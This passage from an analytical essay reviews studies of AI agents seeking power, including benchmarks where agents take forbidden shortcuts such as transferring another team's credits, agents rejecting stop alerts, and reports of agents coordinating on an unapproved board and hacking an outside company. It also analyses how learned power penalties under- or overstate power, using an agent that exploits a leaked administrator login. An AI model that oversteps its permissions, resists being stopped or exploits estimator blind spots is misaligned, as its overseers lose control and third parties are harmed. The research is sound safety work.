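*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents a benchmark built around that kind of choice. An agent works at a computer terminal on one of seven office tasks. Each task has an official way to finish and a shortcut, which often involves taking resources, using someone else's access or evading a control. In one task, a cloud service is running out of credits. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, but it could also use a transfer tool to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent must submit a computing job before a deadline and could do so under a more privileged account than its own.

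Each task comes in eight versions, and ten models attempted each version three times, which makes 1,680 runs. A program checks the final state of the computer to see whether the agent took the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also adjusted two runs by hand. In total, 86 runs (5.1%) contained the shortcut. The counts by version, which follow from the reported total and the differences between versions, are these:

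| Version of the task | Shortcut taken (of 210 runs) |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Same, with signs that someone is watching | 6 |
| Same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help with the task | 1 |
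| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route blocked | 37 |

The most useful comparisons change only the value of the shortcut. When policy allowed it, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the task and once if it did not, so agents in these tests did not collect power for its own sake. When policy forbade it, blocking the official route made the shortcut the only way to finish, and the number of times agents took it rose from 4 to 37, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that the task was critical made no difference.

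The logs fit this reading. Other language models reviewed the 86 runs and classified 83 as showing a shortcut taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first. In one blocked version of the credit task, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both used the approved measures first and ended up 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 then took the credits from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

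Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have none. Three of the seven tasks account for 73 cases. Because the cases are so concentrated, the 5.1% average doesn't represent a typical model or task. Some of the shortcuts, such as forging a submission, give the agent little lasting power, so the benchmark is a better measure of rule-breaking in pursuit of a task than of power.

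In a small follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When the models could instead finish the task by filing a report on what was blocking them, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18 runs, and the other 14 ended with an accepted report. Designers can apparently weaken the pull toward power by changing what the task rewards, without estimating power. But a written reminder of the policy, with the reward unchanged, also reduced the count to 4, so the follow-up cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the reminder.

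METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a larger case, outside any controlled comparison, in which OpenAI agents under test coordinated on an unapproved message board and hacked the company Hugging Face over several days. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that the agents at first wanted a way around the automated scoring, and that many believed their tasks were impossible.

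### When power is beside the point

Attempts to measure the conflict between reward and good behaviour go back at least to MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark in which Pan and colleagues put agents in text-based games. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) takes its definition of power-seeking from that work, covering acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

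In one study, seven models acted as administrators of a Linux computer and worked through a queue of ten tasks, such as configuring remote access or adding a user. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without extra power, although extra power might look helpful. Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 attempted tasks. Another language model then read the commands and the agent's stated reasoning, and flagged any power-seeking.

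It flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags, which reduces the rate to 1.4%. They also agreed that every unflagged task they checked was harmless, but they checked only a sample, and Azarm and colleagues assumed the rest were harmless. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases look like confusion, because it read the names of later tasks in the queue, guessed what they required and started on them without instructions.

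In some conditions the system prompt warned the agent that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. This gave the agent a reason to protect itself, but the rate of power-seeking did not rise. It was 2.0% with no warning and 1.0% with the warning alone. When the prompt said that reviewers would look for shortcuts, the rate was 2.14% with or without the warning. Each condition had 700 tasks, so 2.0% and 1.0% are 14 and 7 cases, too few to conclude that the warning reduced power-seeking.

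Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts. Agents that needed 16 to 20 turns on a task showed it 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for agents that finished within five. The pattern held when Azarm and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. This may be because agents seek more access when ordinary methods fail, as in the blocked version of the office tasks. But longer attempts also contain more commands that a judge could flag, and confused agents take more turns.

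The low overall rate depends on what counts as power-seeking. Partway through some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent the agents a security alert with a code telling them to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, mostly on the grounds that the message might be fake. They scored these refusals separately as resistance to goal modification, though their own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. An agent that suspects a forged message may be behaving sensibly, but the result would be much the same for an operator trying to stop it.

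### Training on checkable rewards

Both benchmarks test finished models, but the link between reward and power might also depend on how much a model has been optimized for reward. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from many points in its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards the correct ones.

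The team gave 16 copies of the model the same 76 prompts about matters such as evading shutdown, hacking or deceiving people. A judge model decided whether each answer expressed that kind of reasoning. Before preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, 19 of the 76 answers did (25.0%). After preference training, but before reinforcement learning, 29 did. The number peaked at 35 (46.1%) early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 9 (11.8%) by the end. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the team tested only the beginning and the end.

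Most of the initial rise therefore came before the model earned any reward from the checking program. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the later fall reflects what the reward covers, since a model has little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown when it is rewarded for a correct proof or a passing program. This would fit the earlier point that the link between reward and power depends on the task the designers choose. Alternatively, later training may have changed how the model talks about such subjects without changing what it would do.

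The evidence is weak in other ways. The study measures written answers, and a model can describe a plan to avoid shutdown without having the chance to carry it out. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 69% of answers overall, and on 55% at the peak. Statistical tests support the fall between the first and last copies, though the abstract and the body of the paper give different p-values for it.

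### Where the link appears

The first premise depends on the correlation between task value and true power across the options open to one agent, and none of these studies computes it. The experiments on agents do indicate when that correlation should be high or low.

In the office tasks, agents finished by the official route in 95.7% of runs when that route was open. The shortcut would then have added almost no reward for an agent that cared only about finishing, so the link between reward and power would have been close to zero. When the designers blocked the official route, the shortcut was worth the whole task reward, and the link was about as strong as possible. Yet agents took the shortcut in only 37 of those 210 runs. The other runs mostly reflect training to follow rules or a failure to find the shortcut, rather than a lack of reward for taking it. Rates of power-seeking are therefore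 a poor guide to the link and probably understate it.

When an agent's ordinary route is blocked, a smaller error in the power estimate can also be enough to make it choose a high-power option. Suppose the IT department stops answering, and the ticket agent's ordinary route resolves only 4 tickets an hour instead of 10. At the earlier penalty weight of 2 tickets per bit, the ordinary route now scores $4-6=-2$. The administrator login still scores $16-16=0$, the same as logging off. Across the agent's five options, the correlation between tickets and power rises only slightly, from 0.87 to 0.93. But any understatement of the login's power now makes it the best option, whereas before the estimator had to understate it by more than 2 bits.

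## Whether high-power situations are rare in the estimator's data

The size of the estimator's error about the login depends partly on how many similar situations its training data contain. The second premise is that they contain few. But a situation can be called rare because few agents anywhere get into it, because it seldom appears in the estimator's training data, or because the penalized agent seldom gets into it once it is at work.

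The power estimate is unreliable only for situations that are rare in the estimator's training data. An unreliable estimate does harm only if the situation is not rare for the penalized agent. For example, a wrong estimate for a login has no effect if the agent never encounters a login. The worry therefore applies only if the estimator's data do not match the agent's behaviour.

Designers can easily overlook such a mismatch. Suppose agents use the login in one of every 1,000 logged steps, and the estimator is 4 bits too low on those steps and exact on all others. Its average error on held-out logs is then 0.004 bits. If the penalized agent spends half its steps using the login, the average error over its steps is 2 bits. For the same reason, it is only mildly reassuring that Song and colleagues' estimates stabilized after about half of their sessions. Those estimates average over all of an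 agent's steps, and an average can stabilize while the estimate for one unusual state is still far off.

### Rare in the world

Agents in ordinary use seldom do anything drastic. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a language model to rate 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% of all calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a person who approves actions.

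But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions. An estimate's accuracy depends mainly on the number of examples of a situation, and much less on their share of the data. If power readings from single sessions scatter around the true value by about 2 bits, the average of 4 sessions is typically off by 1 bit and the average of 400 by 0.1. This holds whether the 400 sessions are most of the data or a thousandth of it. However, a neural network trained to minimize its average error may still be inaccurate on a category that contributes little to that average. The 0.8% is also only a loose guide to power, because an action can be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer, and still give an agent little control over anything.

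Situations that were rare when an estimator's data was collected can also become common later. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, tracked public software tools for agents and used download counts to approximate their use. Action tools, which change something rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of tools that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer. Most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files, but the use of payment tools is growing fast. A download doesn't prove that any agent used the tool. Still, an estimator trained on logs from 2024 would probably have few examples of situations that have since become common.

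### Reaching a powerful state by chance

Suppose a powerful state lies behind eight choices, each with five options, only one of which is right, and any mistake ends the attempt. An explorer that chooses at random gets all eight right with probability $(1/5)^8$, or once in 390,625 attempts. The chance that it misses the state altogether in 100,000 attempts is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{390{,}625}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.256}\approx 0.77.$$

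For a 95% chance of even one example, it needs about 1.17 million attempts. For a hundred examples it needs about 39 million.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge is the standard real example. To earn the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) multiply the chances of completing each part to explain why random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. DQN, a game-playing program that mostly makes the best moves it knows and sometimes acts at random, still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

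The number of examples depends heavily on how narrow the path is. If two of the five options are right at each choice, the explorer succeeds about once in 1,526 attempts, so 100,000 attempts give about 66 examples.

Designers can also start an agent partway along the path to a powerful state, or in the state itself. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough and started their agent near its end, then moved the starting point back step by step as the agent learned. In the eight-choice example, an agent trained this way would need about five attempts to find each right option, or about 40 in all. To collect data for a power estimator, designers could place an agent in the powerful state and record what it does. They would have to know which state that is, be able to reset the environment to it, and be willing to give an agent that much power.

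### Logs from a weaker agent

Most logs come from agents that are trying to do something, so random exploration is a poor model of them. Suppose the agents that produced the logs made each of the eight choices needed to reach the powerful state correctly half the time. They would reach it once in 256 attempts, or about 390 times in 100,000. A newer agent that gets each choice right 95% of the time reaches it in 66% of its attempts. This agent is less than twice as reliable at each choice, but it reaches the powerful state about 170 times as often.

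In this way, a situation can be rare in the data and common for the penalized agent without anyone having made a mistake. In the login experiment by Song and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o with a short memory logged in most of the time, but an estimator trained only on GPT-4o-mini's sessions would have had no successful login to learn from.

Competent agents can produce even less varied logs than random ones. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, point out that in some environments an agent that follows its current best guess keeps undoing its progress toward the unexplored part, so adding a little randomness to that guess does no better than acting completely at random and probably does worse. Agents with a good ordinary route may likewise never try the detour that leads to more power, in which case even a year of their logs would contain no data on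 it.

### Data that designers withhold

Designers have good reasons to rule out the most powerful states, and logs will never cover a state that has been ruled out, however many sessions they include. More sessions help only with states that are allowed but hard to reach, which the logs will eventually cover.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. A contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training but kept some high-risk environments on hold pending human review. It also asked outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and to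 keep API keys (the passwords that programs use) outside the test environment.

OpenAI took similar steps after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and new controls that isolate riskier work from the internet. In mid-August, many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model were still on hold.

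These decisions were about training the agents themselves, and neither company describes training a power estimator. But an estimator trained on logs from such environments would have few or no examples of an agent that holds a working key or an open connection. Repairs to faulty environments may have a similar effect. During a freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems that included reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating), and reinstated them only once they were fixed. It later reported renewed efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour. Some of these environments probably let an agent gain control that its designers never meant it to have. Removing them makes the agent safer, but it also removes the examples that matter most for training a power estimator.

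The estimator's data could still include some high-power situations. OpenAI says it is increasing training on behaviour that could cause harm when models interact with external systems. Anthropic tested a deliberately misaligned model in scenarios where another language model simulated the results of every action, so the tested model could attack infrastructure that did not exist. Designers could train a power estimator on such sessions without granting any real access, but its estimates would then depend on the simulating model's guesses about what the access makes possible.

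An agent that has never held a credential in training might also use one badly, in which case the situation would stay rare for the agent too. This is less reassuring for language models, because their training text covers much of what administrators can do. An estimator built on a pretrained text model, as EELMA is, may also retain some of that knowledge, but its training on logs doesn't test it.

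### When powerful states are the best covered

So far the high-power state has been remote. Often it is central, and then the second premise, that high-power situations are rare in the data, is false. For example, an agent might move through a house with six rooms. The hall has doors to the kitchen, the dining room, the study and a closet. Another door joins the kitchen to the dining room, and another joins the study to an archive. At every step the agent goes through a randomly chosen door of its current room. Its one-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of doors in that room.

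| Room | Doors | Empowerment over one move (bits) | Share of visits in a long walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Kitchen, dining room, study | 2 each | 1 | 1/6 each |
| Closet, archive | 1 each | 0 | 1/12 each |

In the long run, the agent goes through each of the six doors equally often in both directions. Each direction of each door therefore accounts for 1/12 of the moves, and a room's share of the visits is its number of doors divided by 12. In a walk of 12,000 moves, the estimator gets about 4,000 examples from the hall and 1,000 from the closet. Each extra bit of empowerment doubles the number of examples the estimator gets from a room.

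The same rule holds for random walks on any connected network whose links run both ways. Liu and Brunskill show that it covers environments with locally symmetric actions, where the actions that lead from one state to another match, one for one and with equal probabilities, the actions that lead back. Most gridworlds have this property, and Pong roughly does. Song and colleagues checked their estimates on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where a player can also undo any move. They started each session from one of its 81 configurations at random, so no configuration was hard to reach. Their good results there come from the kind of environment in which the second premise fails.

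In the house, a patient agent also has little power to gain. No room is more than three moves from any other, so all six rooms have nearly the same POWER when the discount factor is close to 1.

### Hard to enter and easy to leave

A small change to the moves can greatly change how often an agent visits a room. Put nine rooms in a row, and let an agent in any middle room go one room forward or back with equal probability. The last room gets 1/16 of the visits. Suppose instead that a wrong move takes the agent back to the first room, and that the agent can stay in the last room by choosing "forward" again. Liu and Brunskill analyse this chain, and here the last room gets 1/256 of the visits. With five options at each step and only one that leads forward, its share is 1/390,625, the same figure as for the eight choices. Montezuma's Revenge has this structure because a player who dies goes back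 to a starting point. Pong restarts too, but from positions spread more evenly over the game, so no part becomes exponentially rare.

A one-way step makes high-power data scarce only if it leads to higher power. An agent that starts each session with a full budget and can only spend it has the most power at the start, so every session's data include its highest-power situation.

A bottleneck can make some situations rare in the data even when every step is reversible. Imagine two offices with 50 desks each. An agent can move between any two desks in the same office, but only a single door connects the offices, joining one desk in the first to one in the second. A very long random walk spends equal time in each office, but a 20-move session that starts at an ordinary desk in the first office reaches the second less than 1% of the time. That still gives several hundred examples in 100,000 sessions,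 but only one or two in 182 sessions, the number in the login experiment. A bottleneck alone therefore matters mostly when sessions are short and few.

Access that someone else must grant is the hardest to cover in the data, because the agent can't be sure of getting it through its own choices. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, stopped work on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. If people usually refuse such requests, the logs contain many requests but few sessions in which the agent has the access.

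### The ticket agent's logs

The ticket queue is like the hall of the house, because the agent returns to it after every ticket. A year of logs contains a huge number of examples of the agent's ordinary powers, so the second premise is false for those powers and the estimator should judge them well.

The administrator login is different because an agent with an ordinary account cannot get one through its own actions. A customer has to paste it into a ticket by mistake. Suppose this happens in one ticket out of 100,000. At 10 tickets an hour, a single agent comes across a login about once in 10,000 hours, which is more than a year of continuous work. A company that runs 100 agents receives one about every four days. Its logs therefore include dozens of tickets containing a login, but no session in which an agent used one, because all the logged agents kept to their ordinary accounts.

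The penalized agent can log out at any time, but it resolves tickets faster with the login, so it stays logged in as long as its estimated power is low enough. An agent that finds a login at the end of June can spend half the year in a state for which the estimator has no data. The designers could have prevented this by logging a few hundred supervised sessions in which agents repaired accounts with administrator access, but this would have meant giving agents that access.

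## Whether learned estimators overstate or understate unfamiliar power

An estimator that has no data on the administrator login still returns an estimate for it. The agent uses the login if that estimate is more than 2 bits below the true value of 8 bits.

Overestimating power can make the agent reject a better option. Suppose the company introduces a new form with which the agent can resolve 12 tickets an hour, and the form raises the agent's power only from 3 bits to 3.5. With a correct estimate, the form scores $12-7=5$ and beats the ordinary route, which scores 4. If the estimator has never seen the form and overstates its power by 1 bit, the form scores 3 and the agent ignores it. The company then resolves two fewer tickets an hour than it could, but nobody's mailbox is at risk. The direction of the error depends largely on how the estimator works.

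### Networks that fall back on the average answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that neural networks' predictions drifted toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This pattern is more regular than the erratic behavior that machine-learning researchers have often assumed. The constant was usually close to the best single prediction to use for every training example without seeing the input. For a network trained to minimize squared error, that is the average of the training targets.

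They tested this on eight datasets of images and text. For example, they trained networks on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same kinds of object. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant. The trend held for three training objectives and for different kinds of network.

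In their explanation, each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector. Training tunes the weights to the few directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the fixed vectors determine most of the output. In the networks Kang and colleagues examined, the fixed vectors alone produced an output close to the average answer.

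A power estimator that behaves this way understates exceptional power. If the logged sessions average 3 bits, full reversion gives the login an estimate of 3 bits. Its penalty is then 6 tickets instead of 16, and it scores 10 against the ordinary route's 4. Partial reversion can also make the login score higher than the ordinary route, once the estimate drops below 6 bits, more than 40% of the way from 8 to 3. Reversion also overstates power in unfamiliar situations that offer little of it. A read-only account with 1 bit of power would be penalized as if it had 3.

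Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. When they altered images of handwritten digits to make a network misclassify them, its predictions were further from the constant than on ordinary digits. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs moved toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but rose as speckled noise increased, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A power estimator could overestimate power for a similar reason. If pages with more buttons were associated with more power in the logs, the estimator might give a very high estimate for an administration page with hundreds of buttons.

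Their measurements are also informative only when the unfamiliar inputs have roughly the same mix of correct answers as the training data. The login doesn't meet that condition, because its power is higher than any in the logs. The proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the correct answer, so reversion should still occur, but this is an extrapolation from their results.

In one experiment, reversion made an agent more cautious. The agent could name the object in an image, earning 1 if right and losing 4 if wrong, or abstain and earn 0. With ten equally common kinds of object, a guess made without looking earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ on average. As the images became noisier, the predictions of a network trained to estimate these rewards drifted toward −3.5 for every guess and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained.

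In that experiment, the average answer was cautious because most possible guesses were wrong. But most situations in a power estimator's logs give the agent little power, so the average answer there is a low estimate, which is permissive.

### Penalties built on a difference

Reversion affects AUP differently, because AUP penalizes the difference between two values. Suppose the ticket with the login goes to a colleague if the agent does nothing. For some auxiliary reward function, the best return is 9 if the agent takes the login and 4 if it does nothing, so the correct difference is 5.

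Let $x$ and $y$ be the two correct values, and suppose both estimates move a share $r$ of the way toward the same constant $c$. The estimated difference is

$$\big[(1-r)x+rc\big]-\big[(1-r)y+rc\big]=(1-r)(x-y).$$

At $r=0.4$ the difference falls from 5 to 3, and at $r=1$ it is zero. The constant fallback value cancels out of the difference, so making it high would help a penalty on the level of power but not a penalty on a change in power.

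One estimate can revert without the other. On an ordinary ticket, for example, doing nothing is familiar and only taking the login is unfamiliar. If the estimate for taking the login reverts to 3 and the estimate for doing nothing stays at 4, the absolute difference is 1. Under Turner's later proposal to penalize only gains in power, the penalty would be zero, because taking the login would appear to reduce power.

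A network may also have a separate output for each action, as Kang and colleagues' reward-predicting networks did. Each output then reverts to the average for its own action, and the penalty becomes the usual gap between that action and doing nothing. For example, clicking a link would be penalized as an average click, whatever the link opened.

Song and colleagues' estimator also takes the difference between a score that includes the agent's action and one that doesn't. If both scores reverted to the same constant, the estimated influence would be zero. Kang and colleagues did not test networks of this kind, which learn by comparing real and false continuations.

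### The cap on contrastive estimates

Researchers call that kind of training contrastive. If the network has to pick the real later observation out of $K$ candidates, and $q$ is the probability it gives to the real one, the standard estimate of the information, in bits, is

$$\log_2 K+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q\right].$$

A network that guesses blindly gives each of the $K$ observations a probability of $1/K$, and the estimate is 0. A perfect network gives the real observation a probability of 1, and the estimate is $\log_2 K$, which is the maximum because a probability can't exceed 1. With 256 observations the ceiling is 8 bits, so an agent with 12 bits of empowerment gets an estimate of at most 8. Raising the ceiling to 12 bits takes 4,096 observations, and each further bit doubles the number.

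Such an estimate saturates, meaning it stops rising while true power keeps rising. At 2 tickets per bit, no penalty can then exceed 16 tickets, so any option that resolves more than 20 tickets an hour scores higher than the ordinary route. Suppose a login for the company's entire network gives the agent 12 bits and 21 tickets an hour. The login's correct score is $21-24=-3$, but its estimated score is at least $21-16=5$.

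McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, measured the shortfall on artificial data for which they could calculate the right answer. The estimators saw 128 samples at each training step, which puts the ceiling at 7 bits. The figures below are converted from natural-logarithm units to bits. The last column gives the results of their alternative method.

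| True information (bits) | Contrastive estimate | Difference-of-entropies estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 150.3 |

The contrastive estimate was a third too low even in the first row, where the true figure was below the ceiling.

An estimator of an agent's influence may hit its ceiling sooner than the agent's true influence would suggest, because it has to subtract what the situation alone reveals about the future to isolate the effect of the action. Suppose the current ticket already narrows down the later observations by 10 bits, because other sessions concern other customers, and the login adds 8 bits. The totals are then 18 bits with the login and 10 bits without it. With 256 observations, the estimate of each total is at most 8 bits, so the estimated difference can be zero.

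Song and colleagues avoid this hard ceiling by subtracting the network's raw scores, which have no fixed maximum, instead of the capped estimates. They note that training with a finite number of comparison observations can still leave an error, but they don't establish whether it overstates or understates power. Their averages for WebArena and the airline tasks were all below 1 bit, so those tests are little evidence of how the method would handle 8 or 12 bits.

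Raw scores may also level off in practice, for a reason that *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) describes. In a video with many moving objects, a network can pick out the real next frame from a random selection by following only a few of the objects, so training does little to teach it about the others. Likewise, a network that has learned that administrator pages follow a login can already pick out the real continuation. It may never learn how many different things the agent could do on those pages, which is most of what the login adds to the agent's power.

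### What an estimator can guarantee

Designers might hope for a better method that avoids the problem altogether. McAllester and Stratos prove a limit that applies to every method of a certain kind. Take any procedure that turns $N$ samples into a number and that guarantees, whatever the data look like, that this number is no higher than the true information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any data source and at least 50 samples, the number is at most

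$$2\ln N+5$$

with probability at least 0.96. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The proof relies on the difficulty of telling a very large number of possible outcomes from an even larger one. Information can't exceed the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how unpredictable they are, so a guaranteed minimum for information is also a guaranteed minimum for entropy. Given a source with an enormous number of possible outcomes, one can build a second source that keeps the $kN^2$ most likely outcomes at their original probabilities, for some number $k$, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another $kN^2$. The second source has only $2kN^2$ outcomes, so its entropy is at most $\ln(2kN^2)$.

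A sample of $N$ contains about $N^2/2$ pairs, and each rare outcome has a probability of at most $1/(kN^2)$, so the chance that any rare outcome appears twice is only about $1/(2k)$. Without such a repeat, nothing in the samples distinguishes the original source from the impostor. A procedure that is safe for the impostor must return at most $\ln(2kN^2)$, so the same limit applies to what it returns for the original. Setting $k$ to about 74 gives the formula above.

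For example, suppose 1,000 logged sessions with a login all end with the company's computers in different configurations. We would expect this with 148 million equally likely configurations, or with any larger number. The highest figure that the sessions could guarantee is about 27 bits.

The limit wouldn't stop designers from certifying the login's 8 bits, but it matters for agents with very fine control. An agent that can save any 20-letter string to a file has 94 bits of empowerment, and certifying that figure would take more than 11 trillion samples.

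The theorem concerns guarantees, and an estimate can be accurate without one. McAllester and Stratos's alternative trains one model to predict the outcomes on their own and another to predict them given the second variable, then subtracts the second model's prediction error from the first's. In the table, its estimate is off by 2% in the hardest case. But McAllester and Stratos chose each estimator's settings by comparing its results with the true answer, which the designers of a power penalty wouldn't have. The method can also overestimate or underestimate the information. On mismatched pairs of English and German sentences, where the true information should be near zero, it returned −2.6 bits.

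A guaranteed lower bound on power is also unsafe to use as a penalty, because every error makes the penalty too small. Designers who want to be safe need an upper bound. Empowerment has a simple one, the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to the agent. But an ordinary account and an administrator account may accept the same keystrokes, and this bound would then give them the same penalty.

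### Upward errors from taking a maximum

AUP and POWER rely on the best return an agent could get, and learned estimates of a maximum tend to be too high. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, and the estimate for each is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5 even though each estimate is unbiased. With five such actions, the average rises to 5.94.

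Q-learning, a common way to train these networks, carries the error into its training targets, because the target for an action is its reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimated value among the next actions. If every state has two actions like these and the errors stay the same size throughout training, the overstatement $B$ satisfies $B=\gamma(B+0.5)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ it grows to 4.5.

The overstatement disappears when one action is clearly better. If the two actions are worth 8 and 5, errors of 1 never change which one looks best, and the estimate of the maximum averages 8. The bias is therefore largest when an agent has many options of similar value and little data about them, as it easily could just after acquiring an administrator login.

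Whether this raises the AUP penalty depends on where the overstatement occurs. Let $u_a$ be the overstatement in the value of taking the login and $u_\varnothing$ the overstatement in the value of doing nothing. With the earlier values of 9 and 4, the estimated difference is

$$(9+u_a)-(4+u_\varnothing)=5+u_a-u_\varnothing.$$

If the login leads to unfamiliar states and doing nothing leads back to the familiar queue, $u_a$ is larger and the penalty is too high. If both actions lead to equally unfamiliar states, the errors cancel.

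The errors also nearly cancel if the agent can take the login later. Suppose the ticket stays on the screen when the agent does nothing. Waiting one step is then worth $0.9\times9=8.1$, because the agent can still take the login afterward, and the correct difference between taking the login and waiting is 0.9. If the estimate for the login is too high by 2, the estimate for waiting is too high by 0.9 of that, or 1.8. The penalty rises from 0.9 to 1.1, an increase of 0.2, which is a tenth of the original error.

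Overstating a value is not always the safer error, because AUP penalizes losses as well as gains. Once the agent holds the login, logging out lowers its attainable utility from 9 to 4. If the estimator overstates the value of staying logged in, the penalty for logging out is too large, and the agent has a stronger reason to keep the access. A penalty on gains alone doesn't create this incentive.

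The absolute value in AUP produces another upward error. If an action changes nothing, and the two estimates err independently by 1 in either direction, the estimated difference is −2, 0, 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its absolute value averages 1, so the agent is penalized for a harmless action. When the true difference is 5, the same errors cancel out and the average penalty is correct. Such random errors therefore make an agent avoid harmless actions without making it more reluctant to gain power.

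Averaging over more auxiliary reward functions can't remove the overstatement, because the error has the same sign for each of them. Double Q-learning, a common remedy, chooses the best action with one network and estimates its value with another. This reduces the overstatement but can make the estimates too low, which may be worse for a penalty.

An agent that learns by acting can also correct an overestimated value by trying the action and getting a worse result than it predicted. An estimator trained on fixed logs can't do this, so its overestimates may persist. But its network may also revert to an average on unfamiliar inputs, which would push it toward understating power. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future research, so their experiments don't settle which effect is stronger.

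### Records in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting tests learned models on a large scale with values beyond their training data. Forecasters now use neural networks trained on decades of reconstructed past weather, alongside models that solve the equations of atmospheric motion. A heat record is hotter than any temperature previously recorded at that location.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies, only a handful of which address records. The broadest of these, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 162,751 local heat records on land in 2020. Three neural models generally beat a leading physics-based model across all cases combined, but they underestimated how often records happened and how extreme they were, and the errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.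 Messori and colleagues conclude that the peer-reviewed evidence favours physics-based models for record-breaking events.

The three models each produce a single forecast. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of the shortfall arises because such models, when trained on squared error, learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 36 °C, and the record is 40 °C. The best forecast by squared error is 37.8 °C, which is below the record even though the model may have judged the odds correctly.

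They therefore used land temperatures from 2022 to test two neural models that produce a range of possible outcomes. Both were close to correct, as records occurred about 0.97 times as often as one model predicted and 0.94 to 0.96 times as often as the other predicted. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the physics-based system predicted. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 of the physics-based system's forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the neural models.

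Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, examined heat further beyond the old records and found the predicted probabilities less reliable. They compared four neural systems with the same physics-based one, also for 2022. They measured how far each record exceeded the previous one in local standard deviations of that month's maximum from year to year. Two days ahead, two of the neural systems predicted heat more than two standard deviations beyond the record 2.2 and 2.5 times as often as it occurred, and the other two predicted it about two thirds as often as it occurred. All four still had better overall scores than the physics-based system, which predicted such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 cases, some of which may belong to the same heatwaves.

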